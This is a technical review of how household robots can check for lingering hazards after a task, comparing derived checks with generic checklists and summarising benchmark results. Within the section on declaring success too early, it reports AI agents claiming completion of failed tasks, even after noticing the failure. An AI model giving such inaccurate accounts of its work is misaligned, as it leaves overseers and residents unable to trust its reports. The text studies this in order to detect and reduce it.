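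By this definition, the pasta dinner has nine side effects, which are the ten lasting effects minus the cooked pasta. The basic method gives them all the same weight, so a cut packet counts as much as a lit burner. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not single out the harmful ones.

Their main proposal is to judge side effects by whether other people can still do what they want afterwards. They imagine roommates sharing a kitchen, each of whom should leave it usable for the next cook. This is a good way to find obstructions, but it can miss dangers. A lit burner doesn't stop the next person from cooking, and a knife left on the counter is even easier to reach than one in the drawer, so both need hazard rules.

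Minimising side effects is also slow. Ordinary planning took about half a second on each of the 12 test problems, while preparing and solving the version with the audit took between 7 and 213 seconds. Tripling the number of objects in one problem by adding irrelevant ones raised the time from about 8 seconds to 213. Every resulting plan still had side effects. Comparing a finished trace with a few rules takes almost no computation, but it can only find hazards, not prevent them.

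### Writing the hazard rules

Many hazard rules share the form "whenever x is on, x must be off at some later point". In temporal logic:

□(on(x) → ◇off(x))

This generalises the burner condition to any appliance. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), which describes a system for enforcing constraints on robots, includes it among the examples that teach a language model to translate English instructions into logic.

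Zhan and colleagues show how to produce such rules in bulk. Two experts labelled types of household object with general properties, such as "dangerous appliance", "liquid" or "sophisticated electronics". Four experts then wrote rule templates for these properties. For each new scene, the software fills in the templates with the objects present. If a scene has a stove and a washing machine, each gets its own switch-off rule. Supporting a new appliance therefore only requires labelling it.

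They fill in the templates for the whole scene, so "cook some food" comes with switch-off rules for the microwave, the toaster and the stove fan as well as the oven. With a trace, the robot can check only the appliances it used. But the wider set would cover the iron in the pasta example, if the robot knew the iron was there and on.

Experts can disagree about what belongs in the rules. One of the templates forbids sharp objects on seats but not on counters. In another example, Zhan and colleagues require the robot to put the knife down after cutting. The robot in the pasta example meets this requirement by leaving the knife on the counter, but that isn't safe in a home with small children, so residents should be able to add their own rules.

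The switch-off rule has no deadline, so a robot that works all afternoon can leave the burner on the whole time without breaking it. Zhan and colleagues suggest a version with a ten-minute limit, although boiling water and cooking pasta can easily take longer. *ProbGuard* (2025), which describes a monitor that predicts rule violations, has a more practical version in which the robot must not be out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. Both rules have to run during the task, because a check at the end comes too late.

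Language models are fairly good at putting switch-off rules into logic. Zhan and colleagues had models translate safety requirements from English into logical formulas, then tested whether the formulas were equivalent to the correct ones. Four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, got 95% to 99% of the rules about ordering right, which include "if it is on, turn it off eventually". They got only 37% to 79% of the rules about states that must never occur right. Most of the difficulty was with conditional prohibitions, such as keeping paper away from the stove while it is on.

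Instead of using rules, one could ask a language model whether a run was safe. When Zhan and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, it recognised 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe ones it either called the run safe or pointed to the wrong problem. The comparison probably favours explicit rules, since the benchmark uses such rules to define safety. Even so, a model that misses this many hazards shouldn't be the only way to decide what to check.

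### Adding a remedy to each rule

A robot that finds the burner on also needs to know what to do about it. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, a system that helps AI agents respond to their own accidents, write each rule in three parts. The trigger is an action that activates the rule, the check describes the dangerous situation in plain English, and the remedy tells the agent how to make things safe. Here is one of their rules in paraphrase, next to a rule of the same form for the burner:

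| Part | Rule for spilled liquid in *AIR* | Rule for the burner |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot pours something | The robot turns on a heat source |
| Check | There is liquid on an electrical appliance | The heat source is still on |
| Remedy | Turn off the appliance, then clean up the liquid | Turn off the heat source |

(The post-cautions of Lu and colleagues also have triggers.)

The robot should check the two rules at different times. *AIR* runs a check immediately after the action that triggers it, and ends the task once the agent has carried out the remedy. That timing is right for the rule about coffee on a television. Under the burner rule, though, the robot would turn on the burner, find that it is on, turn it off again and end the task without cooking dinner. For an end-of-task check, the trigger should add the check to the list, and the robot should run it only when the work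 is done.

Xiao and colleagues tested their system with GPT-5 on simulated household tasks from ten categories of hazard, with two to five handwritten rules for each category. The rules detected all 143 incidents that the robot caused. They raised no false alarms in 50 similar but harmless tasks, although the checks made those tasks take 1.44 times as long. When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own response, it fixed 81% of incidents instead of 92% and took longer to respond. Storing a remedy with each hazard rule is therefore worthwhile, even if the robot uses a capable model.

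They also had GPT-5 write the rules, which detected 96% of the incidents in household tasks. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that ignored other metal objects. Others were too vague, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire. Zhan and colleagues' labels help with both problems, because a rule about "metal objects" covers spoons and foil but not potatoes.

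### Hazards that the trace records as reversed

The four derived checks miss the running tap. The trace records on(tap) becoming true at action 3 and false at action 5, so it shows no lasting effect to check. But the gripper slipped during action 5, and the tap stayed on. Any procedure that derives checks only from lasting effects will miss a hazard whenever the action that should have removed it fails unnoticed.

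Tsai and colleagues want any restriction on using the half-rinsed cloth to stay in place until the robot has evidence about that particular cloth, from a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model. By the same principle, an entry that merely assumes the tap is off should not remove the tap from the list of checks.

The repair is a small change to the procedure. In the last loop, the robot goes through every change in the trace instead of only the lasting effects:

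```
for each (predicate, value) in trace:
```

Six of the 16 changes now match a hazard rule: the cupboard opening, the tap turning on, the burner turning on, the drawer opening, the robot picking up the knife, and the knife arriving on the counter. Both knife changes lead to the same question, "Is the knife put away?", so the robot has five derived checks, one each for the burner, cupboard, drawer, knife and tap.

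Weld and Etzioni's planner also goes through the effects one by one, so it posts clean-up goals for the same five things. However, it counts the tap goal as met once the plan contains an action to turn the tap off, whereas a robot with a derived check inspects the tap itself.

The robot can still use the lasting effects to predict the result of each check. According to the trace, the burner, the cupboard, the drawer and the knife need attention, so the robot can fix them first and then confirm the result. The tap should be off. If it is running, one of the robot's actions failed, which is a reason to distrust other entries that involve the same gripper.

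The longer list takes more time to check. A robot that puts away groceries in eight cupboards and shuts each one has eight extra questions to answer, even though most of the doors will be shut. It could drop the question for any door it saw close, which is one reason to record whether each effect was observed or assumed. In the pasta example, all 16 entries are assumed, so the tap stays on the list.

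A more cautious robot might check every fixture it touched, whether or not a hazard rule matches. During the pasta dinner it touched the cupboard, tap, burner, drawer and counter. Only the counter didn't already have a check, so the list would grow from five checks to six. But a robot that dusts 20 shelves and windowsills may change nothing that a hazard rule covers. It would then have no derived checks, but under the more cautious policy it would have to revisit all 20 surfaces, without a specific question to answer at each one. Over a full day of housework, the robot would touch most of the fixtures in the home, so the trace would no longer narrow down where to look.

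## Writing a generic household checklist

The author of a generic checklist has to decide in advance what might be wrong in a home they have never seen.

### Where the items come from

Fire services already publish checklists for a similar moment, when people go to bed and stop watching the home. London Fire Brigade's *Bed time fire safety checks* has 12 items, which include switching off the hob and oven, turning off heaters, putting out candles and clearing escape routes. The brigade says the checks take a couple of minutes. Royal Berkshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Bedtime Checklist* (2024) has eight items and includes many of the same checks, and the British government's *Fire safety for parents and child carers* repeats most of them.

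These lists need some editing before a robot can use them. For example, "Never smoke in bed" is advice about a habit, not something to inspect. Because the lists are about fire, they omit taps, knives and wet floors. After the pasta dinner, a robot following them would check the burner and the iron, which is covered by the item on turning off and unplugging appliances. Unplugging everything would also make the toaster safer, but the robot would still miss the water underneath it.

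The US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with a wider range of injuries. Its *Safety for Older Consumers* starts from an estimate that 1.4 million people aged 65 and over go to an emergency room each year with injuries associated with consumer products. Most of its ten main items concern equipment and planning, such as smoke alarms and an escape plan. Three describe conditions a robot is likely to change during housework: clear walking surfaces, heat sources kept away from anything that burns, and medicines and matches kept out of children's reach.

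In *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, Mullen, Goyal and colleagues describe SafetyDetect, an Amazon dataset of simulated homes that contain hazards. They chose the hazards from large studies of household dangers, including the main causes of death among American children. They left out car accidents, which don't happen in the home, and firearms, which they did not feel comfortable addressing. They also asked ten people what they would want a robot patrolling their home to detect, and added broken items, such as a glass that a pet has knocked over, based on the answers. The final list has 13 types of hazard: six that endanger anyone, three that are unsanitary and four that endanger children.

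Two later projects use the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the reports into questions about safe behaviour. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the reports with hazards suggested by a language model, because the reports include rare accidents that synthetic data often leaves out.

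Injury records are a good guide to what hurts people, but they mostly describe accidents people cause themselves, and a robot may make different mistakes. They also don't count damage to property, so a list based only on these records would probably omit a running tap, which rarely sends anyone to hospital.

### Thirty principles from a language model

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the first draft of the safety principles for IS-Bench. For each household scene, the model received a picture, a list of the objects and a list of chores that a robot might do there. It had to write at least 15 safety tips, which had to meet four conditions:

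- A robot must be able to follow the tip. A warning not to swallow medicine by accident is useless to a robot, but it can store food and medicine separately.
- The tip should be general. Instead of one tip about power outlets and watering flowers and another about phones and pouring tea, the model should write a single tip about keeping electrical devices away from water.
- The tip should say what to do, not what to avoid.
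- The tip should prevent harm to people, not to the robot.

The researchers then manually removed risks that were extremely rare or difficult to simulate. This left 30 principles in ten categories: fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping, slipping, breakage, water spills, sharp objects, chemicals, and food contamination.

A benchmark can reasonably leave out a hazard because it is hard to simulate, but a checklist for a real home can't. Even among the 30 principles, nine have no formal test in the simulator. They include drying the floor after cleaning, wiping up spills on a wooden countertop and storing sharp tools securely, which resemble three of the hazards in the pasta example. For these nine, Lu and colleagues test only whether a model names the risk before it starts planning.

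Fourteen of the principles describe precautions to take before an action, such as letting hot liquid cool before it goes in the fridge. The other 16 are post-cautions, and these are the ones to use for an end-of-task checklist. (The labels on the two principles about sharp objects seem to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the count.)

Many post-cautions have triggers, which makes them more like the hazard rules for derived checks than items in a generic checklist. Without its trigger, the principle about turning off burners and appliances becomes the generic question "Are all burners and heating appliances off?", which also covers an iron that a resident left on. But removing triggers doesn't add hazards that the list lacks. GPT-4o was prompted for risks that the robot itself might cause, and none of the 30 principles is about locking the front door.

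### Broad or specific questions

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave robots very broad definitions of what to look for. It defined a fire hazard as any condition that could start, intensify or spread a fire. This covers cases that no checklist author would list, such as a pillow on the stove, but the robot has to work out where to look and what counts as a hazard. A specific question such as "Is the hob off?" is much easier to answer, but it doesn't cover the pillow.

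Sermanet and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in "constitutions", lists of plain-English rules that a model reads before it judges whether an instruction to a robot is acceptable. To write some of the rules, they took ordinary photos from homes and offices, had models add a danger such as a small child next to the robot, and asked for rules that would prevent an accident. They compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's judgments agreed with people's.

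The length of the constitution made little difference when the model behaved normally. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics gave 85.1% agreement, and a constitution with 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters gave 87.7%. Sermanet and colleagues then told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution, so that it had to rely more on the text. Agreement fell to 65.1% with the three laws but only to 80.9% with the long constitution. Broad rules therefore work only as well as the model's judgment. Much of the extra text was still unnecessary, because a version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters came within two percentage points of the long one, averaged across the two tests. The models judged proposed actions, not the state of a room after a task, so the exact figures don't apply to end-of-task checks.

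Rules can also cause false alarms if the model applies them too literally. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. A household checklist with the question "Are all appliances off?" would cause a similar false alarm about the fridge, so London Fire Brigade makes an exception for appliances designed to stay on.

### By room or by hazard

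CPSC's *Home Safety Tips For Older Consumers* describes a room-by-room checklist, and Vanderbilt Health's *Household Safety Checklist* is also organized by room. This order suits a robot because it has to visit each room only once. But an author who works this way can forget a room. Pu and colleagues listed hazards for the bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room, study and balcony, but left out the kitchen. It is probably best to write the list by hazard, as Lu and colleagues did, and let the robot sort the questions by room before it sets off.

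### Fixed or adapted to the home

Some items matter only in certain homes. Vanderbilt's list, for example, recommends covers for unused electrical outlets when children are present.

Mullen and colleagues measured how well models account for such differences. Their first score is the share of hazards a model finds. Their second subtracts reports that are irrelevant to the household, such as a knife on the counter in a home without children. GPT-4 scored 96.0% on the first and 90.5% on the second. FLAN-T5-Large, a much smaller model, dropped from 81.3% to 51.2%, so it would have given residents many irrelevant reports.

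A checklist is still generic if its author or the robot chooses items based on who lives in the home and which appliances are there. Items the robot chooses based on what it has just done are closer to derived checks.

### How long the list should be

Every additional question takes time and creates another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose that a robot needs 15 seconds per question and wrongly reports a problem 2% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent.) The chance of at least one false alarm with n questions is:

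1 − 0.98ⁿ

With eight questions, the inspection takes two minutes and the chance of a false alarm is about 15%. With 30 questions, it takes seven and a half minutes and the chance is about 45%. A resident who gets a false alarm after nearly half of all chores may soon stop paying attention.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a list of only four hazards: firearms, fights, obstructions and spills. Each has a danger level and a response, so the robot reports a spill and drives around it, but sounds a siren if it sees a gun. The system detected simulated hazards reliably, but these were large printed pictures that filled most of the robot's view, and a puddle on a kitchen floor is much harder to see.

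### Detectors that know nothing of the plan

A robot can look around and use a model to identify anything unsafe, instead of working through fixed questions. SafetyDetect tests this in 1,000 simulated scenes with up to five hazards each. The detector has no information about what anyone has been doing in the home.

Mullen and colleagues gave the detector a scene graph and turned each object's position into a short phrase, such as "medication INSIDE livingroom ON floor". GPT-4 labeled every phrase as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children, and found 96% of the hazards. In a comparison of prompts, the detection rate was 94% when the model had to label each phrase and 38.8% when it was only asked to find hazards. Going through the objects one by one is a kind of checklist, so this result supports asking many small questions instead of a single open one.

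The 96% depends on perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the scene graph. Even that graph left out some important details, such as whether a box on the floor was blocking a doorway. In 20 trials with a real robot in a single room with few objects, the detection rate was 89.1%. The software that built the graph from camera images often missed spills. False alarms seemed rare, but Mullen and colleagues could not measure them properly, because the simulator's own scenes contained odd arrangements that the model reported as hazards.

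Yao and colleagues made the task more realistic by removing the scene graph, leaving their simulated robot with only its camera view. The robot can walk, turn and look up or down, and it has 20 steps to find one to five hazards. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of hazards found with the share of reports that are correct. A person scored 98% on a sample of 50 tasks, while the best model without special training, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 34.7%.

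GPT-5.5 found 31% of the hazards, and about 70% of its reports were wrong. It found 57% of trip hazards but only 9% of fire hazards, such as paper next to a stove. Part of the problem was that it hardly explored; 58% of its actions were turns on the spot. When Yao and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good inspections, its score rose from 18.7% to 45.3%. The trained model moved around much more but still missed over 60% of the hazards. Newer models may well do better. A fixed list would avoid some of these failures because the robot would start with an instruction to go and check the stove.

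Other recent benchmarks are less directly relevant. Pu and colleagues (whose benchmark has almost the same name as that of Yao and colleagues) use 438 videos to test whether a model notices a robot's dangerous action in time to stop it. That is useful during a task, but not for inspecting a room afterwards. *SmartBench* (2026) tests language models on data from smart-home devices, including anomalies in which a device's reported status contradicts other readings. In the pasta example, a flow sensor could reveal that the tap was running although the robot had recorded it as off. A smart plug could show that the iron was drawing power, so the robot would not have to go and look.

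### Eight questions for the pasta dinner

Suppose the robot in the pasta example has a checklist of eight questions. Three of them, about the hob, irons and heaters, and walkways, resemble items on the fire services' lists. Four more, about the taps, fridge, floor and knives, have counterparts among the 30 principles. The remaining question is about an open front door, which is one of the hazards in SafetyDetect.

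| Question | Hazard it catches |
|---|---|
| Is the hob off? | Burner on |
| Are the taps off? | Tap still running |
| Is the fridge shut? | None |
| Is the floor dry? | Water on the floor |
| Are the knives put away? | Knife on the counter |
| Are irons and heaters off? | Iron on |
| Are the outside doors locked? | None |
| Are the walkways clear? | None |

If the robot answers every question correctly, it catches five of the eight hazards. It misses the open cupboard, the open drawer and the water under the toaster.

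The checklist could easily have included cupboards and drawers, since one of Lu and colleagues' principles is to close them after taking something out. But a generic question about them would send the robot to every cupboard and drawer in the home to look for a hazard that is rarely serious.

The water under the toaster is a harder case. The checklist covers water on the floor but not on the counter, and the principle about spills mentions only wooden countertops. The question "Is there water near anything electrical?" would cover the toaster in any kitchen, but the robot would find the water only if it looked under the toaster.

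### What the trace cannot contain

The checklist catches the iron, which isn't in the effect trace because the robot never touched it. The trace would also miss milk that someone forgot to put away, or a front door that a visitor left open. New hazards can also appear while the robot is working, for example if a child drops a toy in the hallway. IS-Bench has no hazards of this kind because its simulator models only the changes that the robot causes, a limitation that Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

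Some hazards develop without anyone doing anything. SafetyDetect includes expired food, which may have sat untouched for weeks.

A checklist can also make up for mistakes in the trace. If the robot lit the back burner but recorded the front one, it will still find the lit burner when it checks "Is the hob off?", because that question covers both. The checklist still works if the robot restarts halfway through making dinner and loses its trace.

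## Confirming each check against the real scene

After the pasta dinner, the robot has five derived checks, which it must answer by looking at the kitchen. It can't rely on its effect trace for the answers, because the entry for action 5 wrongly records the tap as off. A robot that trusted this entry would mark the tap check as passed and leave the water running.

*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for humanoid service robots that distinguishes a command the robot has accepted from a task it has completed. If the evidence is insufficient, the robot should keep the obligation open instead of declaring success. A separate verifier judges each simulated run from a recording. The software succeeded in 84.8% of 164 cases with one model and 91.5% with another, which is 9.8 and 18.9 percentage points more than a baseline. However, it also has its own planning and memory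 methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reviewing outcomes.

### What clears a check

Tsai and colleagues require each check to stay open until the robot has fresh evidence about the same object. For the tap, a new camera image of the spout or confirmation from a resident would do. A trusted physical model might be enough for a kettle that always switches itself off when the water boils. If the evidence is missing or out of date, the robot looks again or asks someone.

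They propose to store this information in an "evidence-gated safety memory". Each entry links a safety requirement to an object, the evidence so far and the evidence that would release it. For the tap, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No water is running when the robot stops |
| Object | Kitchen tap |
| Evidence so far | The robot tried to turn the handle in action 5 |
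| Evidence needed | A view of the spout from after action 5, with no water coming out |
| Status | Unresolved |

The robot must keep this entry even when it is no longer useful for the task. A memory designed only for cooking might drop the tap's entry as soon as the pot is full. The robot can remove the entry only if it has new evidence or if someone with the authority to change the requirement releases it, such as a resident who wants the water left running.

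Each check needs a fresh view of the same object the robot acted on. An image from before action 3 may show a dry spout, but it is too old to confirm that the tap is off now. Looking at the front burner doesn't confirm that the back one is off. The robot also has to look for the intended result. If the counter is empty, the knife could have fallen on the floor, so the robot should see the knife in the drawer before shutting the drawer.

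Tsai and colleagues haven't tested this rule. They suggest an experiment with a paint-stained cloth. The final scene always looks the same, but the robot has either verified the cleaning, been interrupted, or merely recorded the cleaning as complete. A robot that follows the rule should reuse the cloth only if it has verified the cleaning.

### Passed, failed or uncertain

Each check needs an "uncertain" result as well as pass and fail, because the robot sometimes can't tell. *ProactiveVLA* (2026) describes a robot that explores its surroundings on its own and a verifier that uses these three verdicts. A task passes only if the images from before and after it clearly confirm every part. It fails if the evidence contradicts the robot's claim. The verdict is "uncertain" if, for example, something blocks the view or the verifier can't identify the object.

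The instructions to the verifier include a case much like the running tap. If the robot reports turning a stove knob, but the images show only that it touched the knob, the verdict must be "failed or uncertain, never passed". The verifier runs separately from the planner and isn't given the overall goal, so its verdict is less likely to be biased towards what the planner expects.

An end-of-task check should test the final state, whether or not anything has changed. If the cupboard was shut at both the start and the end of the task, the check should pass even though the before and after images look the same.

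### Questions made from effects

*DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) compared generic questions that fit any action, such as "Did the robot succeed?", with concrete questions about one object, such as "Is the drawer closed?" The robot took its concrete questions from its action model, much as derived checks do.

The robot follows a plan from a classical planner. The software turns each action's preconditions into questions before the action, and its effects into questions afterwards. Before the robot takes a cup from a cabinet, for example, the questions are whether the cabinet is open and whether the cup is inside. The software sends the questions to GPT-4 with an image from the robot's camera, and GPT-4 outputs "yes", "no" or "skip". If the output indicates that the cabinet is closed, the software corrects the planner's state, and the new plan starts with opening the cabinet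 again. A "skip" changes nothing, because Zhang and colleagues assume that failures are uncommon.

They tested the robot in a simulator on five chores: boiling water in a microwave, bringing in empty bottles, heating a frozen pie, halving an egg and collecting firewood. Actions failed at random. Grasping and cutting failed half the time, while opening, closing and turning on failed 10% of the time. Each method had about 100 runs or slightly more:

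| What the robot asks | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Concrete questions about preconditions and effects | 66.5% |
| Concrete questions about effects only | 53.0% |
| Concrete questions about preconditions only | 41.5% |
| Generic questions before and after each action | 54.0% |
| "Did the robot successfully…?" after each action | 51.8% |
| "Is it possible to…?" before each action | 35.9% |
| Nothing | 17.1% |

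Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge from the action model helps a model more than the name of the action alone, but their results only partly support this. When the robot asked questions only after its actions, it succeeded about equally often with concrete questions (51 of 101 runs) and generic ones (51 of 98). Concrete questions did clearly better only when the robot also asked questions before acting (66.5% against 54.0%), and with so few runs, some of that difference could be luck.

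So concrete wording may not make a question about effects much easier to answer. The stronger argument for derived checks is that the generic question covers only whether the task succeeded. The correct answer to "Did the robot successfully cook the pasta?" is "yes" even when all eight hazards remain.

The preconditions probably helped because the world can change between actions. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the robot picked up a container and then dropped it. It detected the drop only because it checked, before its next action, whether the container was still in its hand. There is no next action at the end of a task, but the designer could treat stopping as an action and make the derived checks its preconditions. The robot could then stop only if, for example, the burner is off and the drawer is shut.

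### The effect that nobody checks

Zhang and colleagues ask the model only about predicates they expect can be judged from a camera image, such as whether something is open or on top of something else. The simulator supplies a few others directly, including whether an object is hot. They class four predicates as imperceptible, including "turned on" and "filled". The robot never asks about these and assumes they are as expected.

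This leaves some of the most dangerous effects unconfirmed. After the pasta dinner, such a robot would ask about the cupboard, the drawer and the knife, but not the burner or the tap. The assumption is false even in their own simulator, where turning something on fails 10% of the time.

Their action model also has no action for turning anything off. When the robot heats the frozen pie, "turned on" becomes true for the oven and stays true, so in the model, every successful run of this task ends with the oven on.

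In a real kitchen, a camera can often detect whether something is on from a flame, an indicator light or running water, though some electric hobs look the same on and off. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) gives the model geometric tools and a record of past states for judging predicates that can't be determined from an image. The system succeeded in 93.3% of simulated tasks, compared with 78.3% for a model that planned directly, but these figures measure planning, not safety. A record of past states is useful for remembering what is inside a closed drawer, but it can't confirm that the tap is off, because it could repeat the mistake from action 5.

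### Looking again from a better angle

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot move when it can't see well enough. To verify a predicate, the software asks a model five versions of the same question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and takes the majority answer. If the answers agree, it also asks whether the view is good enough. If the answers disagree or the view is poor, the model suggests a direction, such as "left" or "closer", and the robot moves that way and tries again.

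If each answer were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all five answers come from the same model and the same image, so they will often be wrong together. A drawer open by a centimetre may look shut however the question is worded. Disagreement is probably more useful as a sign that the robot should move.

Oloo and colleagues also compare concrete and generic questions in simulation. Concrete questions about preconditions and effects gave 66.5% success, effects alone 53.0% and preconditions alone 41.5%. These figures are identical to those in the 2024 paper, including the result for each of the same five chores, and the two papers share nine authors, so the comparison shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It also doesn't test the new idea, because the camera stayed fixed relative to the robot's base.

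The new evidence comes from 100 trials with a real robot, which fetched cups, cut lemons, stored firewood and put away plates. Something unexpected happened in 72 of them. The robot succeeded in 88% of the trials. OK-Robot, which also uses a model to handle surprises but doesn't look for better views, succeeded in 76%, and a system without motion planning in 69%. Looking for better views probably helped, although the systems differ in other ways.

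The procedure would need some changes before it could serve as a safety check. It verifies only the effects that an action makes true. Turning off the burner makes on(burner) false, so the robot wouldn't ask about it. The last row of a triangle table has the same gap. The procedure also has no question template for "turned on". If the robot is still unsure after using all its allowed views, the procedure returns the majority answer. A safety check should instead return "uncertain" and stay on the list.

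### How often the answers are right

*SkillWrapper* (2025) found that a model judged concrete predicates correctly 86.7% of the time in one experiment with real robots and 98.5% of the time in another. If errors were independent, a robot would answer all five checks for the pasta dinner correctly 49% of the time at the lower accuracy and 93% of the time at the higher.

Models can get even seemingly easy checks wrong. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) gives an example in which four models started from the same image and had to report whether a microwave was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 did not. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave, which was already in view, and then gave a wrong answer.

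There is more evidence on the generic question of whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on this question with recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

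The models did well when they could judge success from how an object moved, but badly when success depended on fine contact. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. A drawer that isn't quite shut or a tap that is slightly open may be similarly hard to judge. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't help.

Cropping the recording to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2.3 points. It corrected 223 answers and made 160 correct ones wrong. A derived check names the object to look at, so the robot could use it to choose where to crop, but Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test concrete questions.

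### Declaring success too early

A robot can see a problem and still declare that it has finished. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) describes an agent that had to close a door and then sit down. It sat down, noted that the door was still open, and reported progress with 99% confidence. Another agent had to eat bread, ate an aubergine instead, and inferred that it had eaten the bread.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. It gave two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, 30 simulated tasks such as setting a table or lining up dominoes. The agents had to decide when they were done, and a separate program scored the result without telling them.

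| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended with a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The agents' final images often showed the failure. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave these images to GPT-6 Astra without the history of the run. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and still accepted over 95% of the true ones. Codex runs on the same model, so its mistakes can't all be due to an inability to recognise failures in images. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. In one run, Codex mentioned that a domino had fallen over but still declared the task complete.

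The researchers then tried checking individual actions. After each grasp or placement, the software used the cameras and the robot's own sensors to test whether it had worked. These tests agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Each version had 60 runs, and the counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Version | Failed runs | Failed runs with a claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
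| No action checks | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Report failed actions | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry failed actions | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed. In the last version, the percentage fell only because more runs failed. Only two of the 32 retries fixed a failed grasp.

Checking each action can't replace checking the whole task, because every action can work while the task still fails or leaves a hazard. In the pasta example, a check after action 5 would reveal the running tap. But the actions that created the plan's four remaining hazards all worked, so they would pass. A derived check also starts from an action, but it tests the state of the kitchen when the robot is about to stop.

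### Task success and safety

None of these experiments counted lingering hazards, so their percentages don't show how many hazards a robot would find. A fallen domino counts as a failure even though it is harmless, and a pie in an oven that is still on can count as a success. The results still give good reasons to make the final inspection a separate step, with new images and a model that hasn't just been doing the work. This approach still needs to be tested on burners and wet floors, where it may not work as well as it did for dominoes.

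Some mistakes in a safety check are also more serious than others. If the robot wrongly concludes that the burner is on, it wastes a few seconds on a second look, but if it wrongly concludes that the burner is off, the kitchen may burn down. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed hazards.

For example, the robot could pass the burner only if it looks off from two different angles. Suppose each view has a 10% chance of making a lit burner look off and a 10% chance of making an unlit one look on. If the errors are independent, requiring the burner to look off in both views cuts the chance of missing a lit burner from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 19%. This trade might not be worthwhile if the only goal were to finish more tasks, but for a burner it clearly is.

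## Which list catches more lingering hazards

In the pasta example, the derived checks and the generic checklist each catch five of the eight hazards. Because the example is invented, this tie doesn't show how the two lists would compare in real homes.

None of the following studies compared the lists directly. In a direct comparison, a robot would finish a set of chores, and the researchers would keep the home as the robot left it. The robot would then work through each list separately while the researchers counted the hazards it found, those it missed and the false alarms. Most of the studies instead tested how well robots deal with hazards when they get different kinds of reminders. This evidence is indirect because a robot can have a hazard on its list and still fail to fix it.

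### Triggers in IS-Bench

The most useful data come from IS-Bench, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues in which most safety risks are post-cautions. The simulator scores a post-caution only if the robot performs the action that triggers it.

Ten of the 16 post-caution principles have triggers. Seven of them are:

| Action | Condition that the robot must then meet |
|---|---|
| Turn on a burner or an appliance | It is off after use |
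| Turn on the sink tap | The tap is off after use |
| Open a cabinet | The cabinet is shut |
| Open the refrigerator | The refrigerator is shut |
| Wipe something with a cleaning tool | The tool is away from walkways |
| Pour or spread a chemical | The chemical is away from food |
| Put down a fragile object | The object is on a low surface |

These ten rules have almost the same form as derived checks, which also start from an action and test the state it left behind. A robot with the rules and an accurate effect trace would have nearly every scored post-caution on its list. IS-Bench scores only the kind of hazard that derived checks are designed to find, so it can show how much help robots need with these hazards, but not that derived checks are more complete than a checklist.

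Lu and colleagues measure this with a score called recall:

post-caution recall = (post-cautions triggered and then met) / (post-cautions triggered)

A run counts even if the robot fails the task, so weak models' scores can be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed fewer than 2% of the tasks in one setting but had 100% recall for pre-cautions (the conditions it must meet before a risky action), presumably because it triggered very few of them.

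### Three levels of reminder

Lu and colleagues tested most models with three kinds of prompt. The simplest contains a general reminder to consider safety hazards. With the second, the model writes its own safety tips for the task and the scene, including any clean-up needed afterwards, and then names a preventive measure before each action. The most detailed contains the exact safety conditions for the task.

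None of these is a fixed checklist. The exact conditions resemble a complete set of derived checks, except that the robot has them from the start. Post-caution recall was as follows:

| Model | General reminder | Own safety tips | Exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.2% | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.2% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 84.9% | 89.0% |
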